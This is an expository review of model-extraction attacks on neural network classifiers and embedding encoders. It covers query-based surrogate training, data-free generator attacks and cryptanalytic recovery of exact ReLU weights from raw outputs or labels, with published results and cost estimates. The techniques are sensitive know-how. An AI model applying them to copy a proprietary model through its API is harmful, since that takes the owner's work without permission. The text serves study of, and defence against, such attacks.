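Some attackers choose every input in advance and go through these steps only once. The training works as it does for softmax models. Owners of large networks use much the same method, called knowledge distillation, to train smaller versions of them. But an owner usually has the training data and full access to the original network, and an attacker has neither.

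The main difficulty is choosing the inputs. Adaptive retraining of small models can start from random points in feature space, but random pixels make poor queries for an image classifier. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) tried the approach of Tramèr and colleagues on large image classifiers, and the surrogates did no better than chance. Noise worked tolerably well for Milli and colleagues on handwritten digits, but the task was easy and their target returned probabilities. Attackers have looked for better inputs by altering a few real examples, collecting unrelated photographs or training a second network to generate images.

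### Altering a few real examples

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted a surrogate for making adversarial examples. They assumed label-only access and no training data, but gave the attacker a few realistic images, such as ten of each handwritten digit. The attacker trains a first surrogate on the target's labels for these images, then makes a new input x′ from each existing input x:

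x′ = x + λ · sign(∂f̂_y(x) / ∂x).

Here y is the target's label for x, and f̂_y(x) is the surrogate's probability for that label. The derivative has one component per pixel, and the sign function keeps only each component's sign, so each pixel normally moves up or down by the same step λ. With λ = 0.1 and pixel values from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.5 moves to 0.6 or 0.4. The attacker computes the derivative on the surrogate, which takes no queries, then queries the target for the label of x′. The method is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation after the Jacobian, the matrix of these derivatives for all the classes.

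The surrogate's output changes quickly in the chosen directions, so the attacker needs more examples there to learn what the target does. As written, the formula increases the surrogate's confidence in y. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (Moshruba and Parsa, 2026) describes the same attack using the gradient of the loss, which has the opposite sign and so moves the image towards the decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues got better surrogates by reversing the sign of λ every few rounds, which moves images in both directions.

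They tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on their 50,000 digit images without telling them its architecture or training algorithm. The classifier was 94.97% accurate. One surrogate started from 150 images in the MNIST test set, and another from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. The number of labelled images doubled every round:

| Round | Labelled images, MNIST start | Surrogate's accuracy | Labelled images, trackpad start | Surrogate's accuracy |
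|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 24.86% | 100 | 18.70% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.38% | 400 | 29.79% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.36% | 1,600 | 40.64% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.20% | 6,400 | 67.00% |

Neither surrogate would replace the service well. But when Papernot and colleagues changed pixels by 0.3 in the directions that most increased the surrogate's loss, the target misclassified 84.24% of the images made with the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made with the second. The target would have misclassified about 5% of the original images anyway.

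A rough copy is enough for this purpose because the attacker only needs to know whether to brighten or darken each pixel. Suppose the target's score for the correct class is equally sensitive to all 784 pixels, and the surrogate gives the right direction for 60% of them. The correct changes outnumber the wrong ones by about 157, so the attack has a fifth of the effect it would have with perfect knowledge. If the changes are large, that may still move the image across the decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues found that the surrogates' gradients were correlated with the target's.

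They also concluded that a surrogate's accuracy had no strong correlation with transferability, because a traffic-sign surrogate with 60.12% accuracy produced adversarial examples at least as transferable as those from surrogates with 71.42%. In their tests of nine surrogate architectures on digits, however, accuracy ranged from 69% to 83%, transferability ranged from 43% to 76%, and the correlation between the two was about 0.88. The choice of architecture may explain part of this correlation, since removing the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, reduced transferability the most. Higher accuracy probably helped, although moderate accuracy was enough to fool the target.

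Doubling the dataset every round soon requires a large number of queries. Papernot and colleagues limited that number by doubling for the first few rounds and then altering only a fixed number of randomly chosen images in each later round. Starting from 100 images, three doublings followed by three rounds of 400 new images would take 2,000 queries, instead of the 6,400 needed for six doublings.

The approach works much less well on more varied images. Moshruba and Parsa tried it and three variants with label-only access, 100 starting images and 102,400 queries. Their surrogates had the same architecture as the targets, and the table gives their fidelity on test images:

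| How the attacker alters an image | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (Papernot) | 96.1% | 77.5% | 24.4% |
| Several small gradient steps | 87.0% | 78.7% | 22.6% |
| Several steps towards a random class | 98.4% | 80.7% | 24.9% |
| Random changes in brightness or colour | 83.4% | 72.8% | 30.7% |

On CIFAR-10, random colour changes did better than any of the gradient methods. A likely reason is that a slightly altered photograph of a lorry still shows the same lorry from the same angle, so 100 photographs contain too little variety however many altered versions the attacker makes.

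### Querying with unrelated photographs

The attack in *Knockoff Nets* uses varied photographs, which are easy to find online and can be unrelated to the target's task. Orekondy and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. The attacker sends a large collection of photographs to the target, records the probabilities for every class, and trains a surrogate on the results. The surrogate usually starts as a pretrained network, an available model already trained on a large public dataset.

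Querying the target with random photographs was enough to train a good surrogate, even when its architecture differed from the target's. Choosing photographs by reinforcement learning, which favours the kinds of photograph that have been most useful so far, reduced the number of queries in some cases. Orekondy and colleagues estimated that an attacker could make a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30.

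Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the attack with 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection covering 1,000 categories. Both the targets and the surrogates started from ResNet34, a network pretrained on ImageNet:

| Target's task | Classes | Owner's training images | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 256 | 23,703 | 74.6% | 72.2% |
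| Bird species (CUBS) | 200 | 5,994 | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Eye disease in retina scans | 5 | 85,108 | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 39,209 | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 50,000 | 94.6% | 88.2% |

The results for objects and birds were close to those in the original paper, where the bird surrogate reached 68.0% and its target 76.5%.

Photographs of fire engines could be used to train a network to recognise birds, because a bird classifier processes them using the same colours, textures and shapes that it uses to tell birds apart. It has no "not a bird" class, so it divides its probability among the 200 species. A red object with a black patch might get a higher probability for a species with those markings.

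A simplified case shows how much such answers can reveal. The last layer of ResNet34 is a softmax regression on 512 features calculated by the earlier layers. If the owner of a bird classifier had kept the public features unchanged and trained only this layer, an attacker with the same public network could calculate the features of any photograph. The logarithms of the probability ratios would then give linear equations in the last layer's weights. With exact probabilities for 513 suitable photographs, which need not show birds, the attacker could reproduce all the model's predictions. In the experiments, the owner retrained all the layers, so the target's features no longer exactly matched the public ones.

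Photographs also work when the target returns only labels. In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2021) query the target with random natural images and train the surrogate on the returned labels. They duplicate images from the rarer classes until all the classes are the same size, because unrelated images fall unevenly into the target's classes. They report effective copies on several kinds of task, including copies whose architecture differed from the target's. A preliminary version of their attack predates *Knockoff Nets*.

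The accuracy an attacker loses by seeing only labels depends largely on the number of classes. When Atli and colleagues withheld the probabilities, the accuracy of their traffic-sign surrogate fell only from 92.4% to 91.6%, but the object surrogate fell from 68.5% to 41.9% and the bird surrogate from 54.8% to 18.0%. The figures with probabilities are lower than in the main experiment, so only the difference within each pair is informative. With 200 bird species, a single label doesn't show which of the other 199 were plausible, and some species may rarely come up.

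Images unrelated to the target's task can be used to train a surrogate, but they have to vary in the features that the target uses. On CIFAR-10, the target labeled few of the ImageNet photographs "deer" or "horse", and the surrogate was 11 and 17 percentage points less accurate than the target on those classes, compared with 2 to 7 points on the others. When Atli and colleagues used retina scans as queries against the other four targets, the surrogates' accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 41.9%.

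### Generating inputs without any data

Data-free extraction dispenses with real images altogether. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes two such attacks, MAZE and DFME, which train a generative model to make the queries. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z), and many attacks train it to find images on which the target and the surrogate disagree, as *D-ADD* (2025) explains. The general objective is

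min over f̂, max over G, of the average of D(f(G(z)), f̂(G(z))),

where D measures the difference between two outputs, for example the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The attacker alternates between two kinds of update:

1. Keep the surrogate fixed and change the generator so that the disagreement increases.
2. Keep the generator fixed and train the surrogate on the target's answers to the new images, so that the disagreement decreases.

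The generator's images don't have to be recognisable to a person. Once the surrogate matches the target on one kind of image, producing more of that kind no longer improves the generator's objective, so training shifts it toward other kinds. Some attacks instead search for images that the target classifies with high confidence.

Updating the surrogate is ordinary training, since the target's answers are fixed numbers. To update the generator, the attacker has to know how the disagreement changes with each pixel, and that depends partly on the target's gradient. The attacker can estimate it from differences in the output. Changing each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image separately would take 3,073 queries, because the image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours. A cheaper method is to choose a random direction u of length 1, move the image x a small distance ε in that direction and calculate

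(d / ε) · [D(x + εu) − D(x)] · u,

where d = 3,072 and D(x) is the disagreement on image x. On average over many random directions, this gives very nearly the true gradient. A single estimate takes only two queries but is extremely noisy, so the generator learns slowly. The method also needs precise confidence values, since such a small movement would almost never change the label.

This is much of the reason data-free extraction takes so many queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* puts MAZE and DFME at millions of queries, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets. On CIFAR-10, the attack without gradients that Oksuz and colleagues compare with MEGEX needed 20 million queries to reach 81% accuracy, or 400 for every image in the training set. At Amazon's 2016 price, those queries would have cost $2,000, while the 100,000 that Atli and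 colleagues used to reach 88.2% would have cost $10. Data-free extraction therefore makes most sense for unusual inputs, such as readings from a proprietary sensor, for which an attacker can't find public data.

### Why training doesn't give an exact copy

The surrogates above reproduce many of the target's answers but never all of them. More queries help only up to a point, because different training runs produce different networks that fit the examples about equally well. The runs differ because the optimiser starts from random parameters and processes the examples in a random order.

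Jagielski and colleagues found that copies trained on the same answers agreed with each other on 93.4% of test images and 60.2% of random inputs. This disagreement limits how faithful such copies can be. If one copy matches the target on a fraction a of inputs and another on a fraction b, both match it, and therefore each other, on at least a + b − 1. Two copies that agree on only 60.2% of inputs can't have an average fidelity above 80.1%. On the test images, the limit is 96.7%. A single run might happen to produce a more faithful copy, but the training procedure doesn't favour the target's function over others that fit its answers.

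Moshruba and Parsa's surrogate agreed with its target on 96.1% of handwritten digits but only 60.0% of random inputs, even though it had the target's architecture and learned from 102,400 labels. To obtain functional equivalence, where the copy matches the target on every input, attackers have to calculate the weights directly, which they can do for some ReLU networks.

A target can also give different labels to the same input. Moshruba and Parsa studied spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses over a series of time steps. In their version, the brightness of each pixel sets the probability of a pulse at each step, so the label for an image can change from one query to the next. If the target gives its most common label for an image 60% of the time, no surrogate can match more than 60% of its answers to that image. The researchers call the average of these limits the target's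 output consistency. For their MNIST target, it was 99.7% on test images and 63.6% on random inputs.

Most of the spiking networks' apparent protection against copying came from noise in their answers. Across the four attacks and three datasets, copies of them had fidelity on random inputs 19.1 percentage points lower than copies of ordinary networks. Dividing each result by the target's output consistency reduced the gap to 3.9 points.

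An attacker can reduce this noise by sending every image five times and keeping the most common label. Without repetition, 1.9% of the adversarial examples made with the MNIST surrogate made the spiking target output the class the attacker wanted. With repetition, 12.0% did, about the same share as for the ordinary target. The surrogate's fidelity on test images stayed at about 90%, six points lower than for the ordinary target, and the researchers couldn't explain that difference.

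### Copying embeddings instead of classes

The image classifiers above each perform one fixed task, but many newer models return an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input and can be used for many tasks. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) extracted one such model, GraphCLIP, in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*. Its inputs are graphs, which are sets of linked items such as research papers that cite one another. GraphCLIP converts an item and its neighbours into an embedding, and a separate text encoder does the same for class descriptions such as "a paper about deep learning". The model assigns the item to the class whose description has the most similar embedding, so it can use classes that were not in its training data.

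GraphCLIP's graph encoder learned from written summaries of graphs, which an owner would normally keep private. The text encoder is public. The attacker sends public graphs to the target, records the embeddings g(v), and trains a surrogate encoder ĝ to minimise

Σ ‖ĝ(v) − g(v)‖², summed over the queried items v.

The attacker then combines ĝ with the public text encoder and doesn't need the summaries. Xu and colleagues prove a condition under which this works. Suppose the surrogate's embedding of every queried item is within ε of the target's, and every new item lies within ε of some queried item according to both models. The two models' embeddings of a new item are then at most 3ε apart. Using one embedding instead of the other changes the difference between two descriptions' similarity scores by at most 6ε, so the models choose the same class whenever the surrogate's preferred description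 scores more than 6ε above every other.

The target had 128 million parameters. Averaged over the seven datasets used for evaluation, the results for three smaller surrogates were:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCLIP (target) | 128 million | 62.4% | – |
| GPS surrogate | 11.1 million | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| GAT surrogate | 2.9 million | 62.0% | 83.0% |
| GCN surrogate | 0.95 million | 61.8% | 80.2% |

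The surrogate with the highest fidelity had the lowest accuracy. Xu and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 0.15 percentage points, but in the individual results for this attack, the best surrogate lost 0.44 points. They describe agreement on unseen graphs as nearly perfect, although fidelity on individual datasets ranged from 68% to 94%. For some items, the embeddings can't have been close enough to satisfy the condition in the proof.

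A surrogate with less than 1% of the target's parameters was almost as accurate as the target, and the researchers estimated that the extraction took 0.07% of the target's training time. The surrogate also worked on graphs and classes that the attacker hadn't queried. Unlike a copied bird classifier, which can only recognise the same birds as the original, a copied encoder can be used for new tasks.

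As with photographs, the queries didn't have to come from the same field as the test data. A GCN surrogate trained only on shopping graphs classified the research papers in the Cora dataset with 65.2% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for one trained on academic graphs. One trained only on a social network reached 34.0%, possibly because the network had too little variety. It had only 33,434 members, while the shopping graph had 2.4 million items.

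### How much of the skill came from the target

The accuracy of a surrogate doesn't show how much of its skill the attacker took from the target. Many attackers start with a pretrained network and real data, and they might have built a fairly good model without sending any queries, which is the objection raised in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*. The obvious test is to compare two models:

contribution of the target = A(P, D, target's answers) − A(P, D, other labels).

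A is the accuracy of the resulting model, P is the pretrained network and D is the attacker's data. "Other labels" means the best labels the attacker could get for the same money without querying the target, whether from public datasets, paid annotators or another model.

In Jacobian-based augmentation, the attacker could give each altered image the label of the original instead of querying the target. A handwritten 3 is normally still a 3 after its pixels have changed by 0.1, so a surrogate trained this way might do nearly as well. Moshruba and Parsa's surrogate already agreed with the target on 72% of test images after training on only the 100 starting digits, which anyone could label by hand. Another 102,300 queries raised agreement to 96%, but some of this gain probably came from the altered images themselves and the extra training rather than from the target's labels.

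The rise from 24.86% to 81.20% in Papernot and colleagues' experiment is even harder to interpret. They trained each surrogate from scratch with ten passes over its data, which for the first surrogate was only 150 images. Better training on those images might have raised its accuracy considerably without more queries.

In the experiments with unrelated photographs, the attacker starts without the names of the classes and can't get them from ImageNet. Random guessing among 200 bird species would be right 0.5% of the time, so nearly all of the surrogate's 70.9% accuracy depends on the target's answers. But part of its skill came from the public ResNet34 that both the owner and the attacker started from. The owner added only 5,994 labelled photographs of birds, and the attacker recovered most of the benefit of those labels with 100,000 queries. If the attacker knows that the task is to identify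 birds, the fair comparison is with the accuracy the same public network would reach if trained on as many labelled bird photographs as the query fees would buy.

The everyday-object result is weaker evidence of theft because 42% of the class names also appear in ImageNet, and an attacker who knew the task could have used ImageNet's own labels for those classes. CIFAR-10 has a similar problem, although none of its class names exactly match ImageNet's, because an attacker could relabel ImageNet's many dog breeds as "dog". Traffic signs have no counterpart in ImageNet, so that surrogate's 94.8% accuracy is the clearest sign that information passed from the target.

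Atli and colleagues didn't train a model without the target's answers, but they did vary the target while keeping the attack the same. They replaced the pretrained targets with smaller networks trained from scratch:

| Target | Target's accuracy | ResNet34 surrogate | VGG16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
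| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

The attacker had the same photographs and pretrained networks in each case, so the attacker's pretraining alone can't explain the high scores. The pretrained targets gave answers that were much more useful to the attacker, perhaps because target and surrogate already relied on similar features. The smaller targets also had a different architecture and training algorithm, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining the target. But it suggests that owners who build on public networks make their models easier to copy, and that attacks tested only on such models look more powerful than they are.

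A simple baseline for GraphCLIP would leave out the graph encoder and use the public text encoder to compare each item's text, such as a paper's abstract, directly with the class descriptions. This baseline's accuracy would show how much of the surrogates' 58% to 62% accuracy anyone could get with public tools.

Researchers could often run such a comparison with data they already have. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), which still uses Knockoff Nets as one of its two attacks, splits each dataset into 60% for the owner's training, 20% for the attacker's queries and 20% for testing. The attacker therefore has a third as much data as the owner, from the same source. Training a second model on the attacker's 20% with its true labels would show how well the attacker could do without querying the target.

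## Recovering the exact weights of a ReLU network

If the target is a ReLU network, an attacker can calculate its weights from the places where its output changes slope, whereas training a surrogate doesn't give an exact copy.

As long as no ReLU unit, or neuron, switches on or off, the network is a chain of weighted sums, so its output is a linear function of its input. The neurons therefore divide the input space into regions, each with its own linear function, and the output's slope changes at the borders.

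The simplest example has one input and one neuron:

f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x − 1).

In the network 3·max(0, 2x − 1), the neuron is off below x = 0.5 and on above it, so the slope of the output changes there from 0 to 6. An attacker who sees the raw output can measure where the slope changes and by how much. But 6 is the product of the incoming weight, 2, and the outgoing weight, 3, and no query can determine the two weights individually. The network max(0, 6x − 3) has weights of 6 and 1 and gives the same output for every x, so the attacker can use either.

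A neuron facing the other way, 3·max(0, 1 − 2x), also bends at 0.5. Its slope goes from −6 to 0, which is again an increase of 6. Alone, the two neurons are easy to tell apart because they are flat on different sides. In a larger network, however, the other neurons add slopes of their own, and

3·max(0, 2x − 1) = 3·max(0, 1 − 2x) + 6x − 3.

If the rest of the network contributes an unknown linear function, the attacker can't tell from the bend alone on which side of it the neuron is active, and has to determine that separately.

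### One hidden layer

With several inputs, a neuron with incoming weights w and bias b switches wherever w·x + b = 0. These points, which cryptographers call critical points, form a line in two dimensions and a flat surface, or hyperplane, in more. An attacker can find a critical point with the line search from Milli and colleagues' attack, estimating each slope from two nearby predictions instead of reading a gradient.

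At a critical point x, the attacker measures how sharply the output bends in a direction Δ by taking a small step ε each way:

[f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε = c·|w·Δ|.

The left side would be zero on a straight stretch. The constant c depends on the weights after the neuron and is unknown, but it is the same for every direction.

Suppose the neuron is max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1), its outgoing weight is 3, and the attacker has found the critical point (0.5, 0). The bend measures 6 in the direction (1, 0) and 3 in the direction (0, 1), so the first weight is twice the size of the second. The bend measures 3 in the direction (1, 1), but would measure 9 if both weights had the same sign, so the signs must differ. The attacker writes the weights as (1, −0.5) and chooses a bias of −0.5, which makes the neuron's sum zero at (0.5, 0). All three values are half the true ones.

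A neuron's weights, known up to a common factor, are called its signature. The attacker doesn't need the size of this factor, because the outgoing weight can compensate for it. The attacker still needs its sign, because a negative factor would swap the inputs that turn the neuron on with those that turn it off.

If the weight vectors in the layer are linearly independent, the attacker can find the sign by changing one neuron's sum while holding the others fixed. Suppose the example network has a second neuron, max(0, x₁ − x₂). Moving in the direction (1, 1) leaves its sum unchanged. From (0.5, 0), a step of (0.1, 0.1) raises the first neuron's sum from 0 to 0.1 and the network's output by 0.3. The opposite step lowers the sum to −0.1, but the ReLU still outputs 0, so the network's output stays the same. The first neuron therefore turns on in the direction (1, 1).

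The attacker can now compute the hidden layer's outputs for any input. The final output is a weighted sum of these outputs, so the attacker can find the outgoing weights by solving a system of linear equations.

According to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Jagielski and colleagues were the first to extract a functionally equivalent copy of a ReLU network with one hidden layer from its raw outputs.

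### Removing one layer at a time

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the method to deeper networks in 2020. They compared a neural network to a block cipher, which also alternates linear and non-linear steps, and treated the weights as its secret key. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, describe the attack in detail. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Search random lines for critical points, which may belong to neurons in any layer.
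2. At each point, measure the bend in many directions. Solve for the weights of a neuron in the current layer that would produce those measurements.
3. Group the points that give consistent weights, since they probably belong to the same neuron, and combine the results into one signature.
4. Calculate each neuron's bias from one of its critical points.
5. Find the signs of all the neurons in the layer.
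6. Treat the outputs of the recovered layer as the inputs to the next one, and repeat.

The last layer has no ReLUs, so the attacker can solve for it with the answers already collected.

In layers after the first, the attacker can calculate a neuron's inputs but can't set them freely. The inputs can't be negative, for example, because they come out of ReLUs. When a preceding neuron is off, it outputs zero, so the weight attached to it doesn't affect the measurements. Suppose a neuron's five weights are (2, 4, 1, 3, 5). One critical point might give (1, 2, –, 1.5, –) and another (4, 8, –, –, 10). The first two weights have the ratio 1:2 both times, so the attacker rescales the results and combines them into (2, 4, –, 3, 5). To find the missing weight, the attacker follows the neuron's bend into a region where the third preceding neuron is on.

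The largest network that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 weights. The attack took about 3 million queries, or 30 per weight, and less than an hour of computation. The deepest network they extracted had three hidden layers, of 20, 10 and 10 neurons, and only 1,110 weights.

One obstacle to going further was determining each neuron's sign. In most deep networks the attacker can't change one neuron's sum without changing others, so the 2020 attack had to try every combination of signs in a layer. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, and one of 256 neurons has about 10⁷⁷.

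### Finding signs in polynomial time

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced this search with methods whose running time grows as a power of the number of neurons instead of doubling with each one. Their main method, the neuron wiggle, works without completely isolating the neuron. Starting at one of the neuron's critical points, the attacker makes a small change to the input that should affect that neuron much more than the others, then makes the opposite change from the same point. The ReLU passes the large effect through to the output on the neuron's "on" side and blocks it on the "off" side, so the direction that changes the output more probably leads to the "on" side.

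The other neurons can distort this comparison, so the attacker repeats it at many critical points and combines the results. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found that 200 points per neuron were enough, except possibly in the last hidden layer, for which they developed a separate method. If a neuron in that layer has a very small outgoing weight, almost none of its change reaches the output.

They tested the methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. Finding the signs of all 2,048 neurons took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. But as Liu and colleagues point out, the experiment assumed that the attacker had already recovered every signature. It therefore showed that sign recovery could work at this size without testing the complete attack.

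Later work found problems with both signature recovery and sign recovery. Liu and colleagues report that Foerster and colleagues ran the attack for more than 36 hours on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons without recovering the fourth layer. Signature recovery was the main bottleneck. Foerster and colleagues also found that, for many networks, testing more critical points didn't make uncertain signs more certain. They went back to trying every combination of signs for those neurons, which again takes exponential time.

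### The first complete attack on eight layers

Liu and colleagues identified two reasons why signature recovery fails in deep networks. The first is a lack of independent measurements. If only two first-layer neurons are active at a critical point, small changes to the input can affect later layers in at most two independent ways. The attacker then has only two independent equations for the three unknown weights of a third-layer neuron with three active inputs.

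In one network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, only about 6% of the fourth layer's critical points gave a unique solution. The attacker can instead keep the whole set of possible solutions at each point. A neuron's true weights must lie in the sets for all of its critical points, so the attacker looks for where two sets intersect. This made at least 90% of the points usable.

The second problem is that a neuron in a deeper layer can look like one in the current layer. Suppose the attacker is recovering layer 3 and finds several critical points of a neuron in layer 4. If the same layer-3 neurons are on at all of these points, layer 3 acts as a fixed weighted sum, and the points give consistent but false layer-3 weights. The 2020 attack accepted any group of more than two consistent points. Liu and colleagues also check whether the supposed boundary has kinks that don't come from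 the recovered layers, and discard unusually small or incomplete groups.

They find the signs by using the neuron wiggle on neurons where its result is clear, then solving linear equations for the others. On an MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, the wiggle alone found 44 of the 56 signs in layers 2 to 8, and the combined method found all of them. On the 1.2-million-parameter CIFAR-10 network, with a limited number of critical points, the wiggle got 15 signs wrong and the combined method got none wrong. In these tests, the attacker knew the preceding layers exactly.

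The complete attack, presented at the Eurocrypt 2026 cryptography conference, used only queries, their raw outputs and the architecture. It recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The relative error in the output was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space.

This method cannot recover some weights, however many bends the attacker finds. If neuron A is off at every input where neuron B in the next layer switches on or off, the attacker cannot learn the weight between them from B's bends. The weight can still affect the output, because A and B may both be on for other inputs.

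### Extracting weights from labels alone

If the API returns only the predicted class, the attacker can't measure slopes. The attacker also can't detect most bends, because every input near a typical critical point gets the same label.

The attacker can, however, see the shape of the decision boundary. The network assigns the class with the highest logit, so the boundary between two classes lies where their logits are equal. Both logits are linear within a region, which makes the boundary flat there. The boundary changes direction where it crosses into another region, because a neuron turns on or off there.

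In three dimensions, the decision boundary resembles a folded sheet of paper. Each crease is a straight line in the plane where some neuron switches. One crease isn't enough to identify that plane, since infinitely many planes contain any given line, but a second crease from the same neuron settles it. The attacker collects creases as follows:

1. Bisect between two inputs with different labels to find a point on the decision boundary.
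2. Find other boundary points close by, and use them to calculate which way this piece of the boundary faces.
3. Move along the piece until it changes direction.
4. Measure which way the new piece faces. The crease is where the two pieces meet.

After grouping the creases that belong to the same neuron, the attacker can calculate that neuron's signature and continue layer by layer as before. As with linear classifiers, the attacker cannot determine the overall scale from labels alone. Adding the same linear function to every logit also leaves every label unchanged.

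Chen and colleagues gave the first method for functionally equivalent extraction from labels, allowing for an unknown overall scale in the output. It works only for two-class networks with a single output, and its running time grows as

n × 2^(n² + n + k)

for n neurons in k hidden layers. With four neurons in two layers this is about 17 million, and with ten it is about 5 × 10³⁴. Later papers describe the number of queries as polynomial, but Chen and colleagues' own estimate for deep networks contains a factor of 2ⁿ. They report extracting networks with up to 100,000 parameters. According to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, none had more than four neurons, so nearly all of those parameters must have connected the input to the first layer.

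Carlini and colleagues developed polynomial-time methods for recovering signatures and signs from labels. They reported using these methods to extract all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers.

To find a neuron's sign, the attack starts at one of the neuron's creases and moves along the decision boundary in two opposite directions. On the "on" side, changes in the neuron's output reach the later layers, so a later neuron should switch sooner. The direction with the shorter distance to a switch gets one vote as the "on" side. A reliable result takes an estimated 100 creases per neuron in the first layer and 1,000 in later ones.

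### Neurons that almost never switch

Any method that relies on bends or creases needs the neuron it is recovering to switch between on and off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that this assumption becomes less realistic as networks get deeper. In trained networks, they found neurons that stayed on or off throughout a large number of queries. The number of queries needed to make certain neurons switch grew exponentially with depth.

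The attack can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it never affects the output. Leaving out a neuron that is always on causes errors that can stop the attack, because its output feeds into every later layer. If a neuron is almost always on, finding a crease may take exponentially many queries, and if it never switches, no crease exists.

Earlier authors had treated always-on neurons as a minor problem. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found them only in networks with random, untrained weights. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker who sees raw outputs doesn't need to identify these neurons, because their linear contribution becomes part of the recovered final layer. The evidence that always-on neurons block extraction mainly concerns attacks that use only predicted labels.

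The remedy proposed by Ito and colleagues, cross-layer extraction, uses creases from the next layer. Suppose that a neuron computes z = x₁ + 2x₂ + 10 and is on for every input the attacker tries. If a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, 3z − u), where u comes from an ordinary neuron, this equals

max(0, 3x₁ + 6x₂ + 30 − u).

The attacker can recover the combined coefficients, 3 and 6, from the next neuron's creases without seeing the first neuron switch. The copy is correct as long as z stays positive.

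Whether extraction from labels takes polynomial time depends on how exact the copy must be. Matching the target even where a rarely switching neuron changes state can take exponentially many queries. An attacker who tolerates errors on an extremely small share of inputs can avoid searching for those changes.

### A complete attack using only labels

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that the experiments on trained networks used a white-box version of Carlini and colleagues' sign recovery. The program calculated the direction of each piece of the decision boundary from the true weights and read the network's internal state to see when a neuron switched. A real attacker would have to measure both through labels, and a small error could look like a crease or hide a real one.

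Carlini and colleagues later added a fully black-box demonstration on a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They constructed this network instead of training it, making its hidden-layer weights orthogonal and adjusting the biases so that each neuron was on about half the time. Ito and colleagues explain that both choices made the signs much easier to find.

Their own method finds signs without any further queries. Each crease separates two flat pieces of the decision boundary, and the attacker has already calculated the direction perpendicular to each piece. This perpendicular contains a contribution from the neuron's weight vector only on the neuron's "on" side, so over many creases, the angle between the two varies more on that side than on the "off" side. In trained networks, many neurons have similar weight vectors, which distorts the angles, so the method corrects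 for the directions of the other neurons in the layer.

With 50 creases per neuron, the method found 506 of 510 signs in layers 2 to 5 of an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. A further check corrected the other four. The earlier method found 337, though its authors had recommended far more creases. Both methods received exact creases and preceding layers in this test.

The complete attack had to work with its own imperfect measurements, and Ito and colleagues tried it only on smaller networks, with 16 neurons per hidden layer. They measured how often each copy gave the same label as its target on 100,000 random inputs:

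| Training data | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| MNIST | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The attack recovered every neuron except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. The recovered signatures were very close to the true weights, which is stronger evidence of success than the agreement on labels. The test inputs were random noise, so the agreement figures don't measure how often the copies would match their targets on real images of digits or clothes.

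Finding the creases used almost all the queries. At Amazon's 2016 price, 5.3 billion queries would have cost about $530,000, and 106 billion about $10.6 million. Training such a small network from scratch would be far cheaper, so the result matters mainly as evidence that the weights can be recovered from labels.

### Headline sizes and complete extractions

The experiments with the largest networks were not complete attacks:

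| Attack | Output used | Largest network reported | Complete black-box attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | Raw values | 100,000 parameters, one hidden layer of 128 | Yes |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | Raw values | 1.2 million parameters, eight hidden layers of 256 | No, assumed known signatures |
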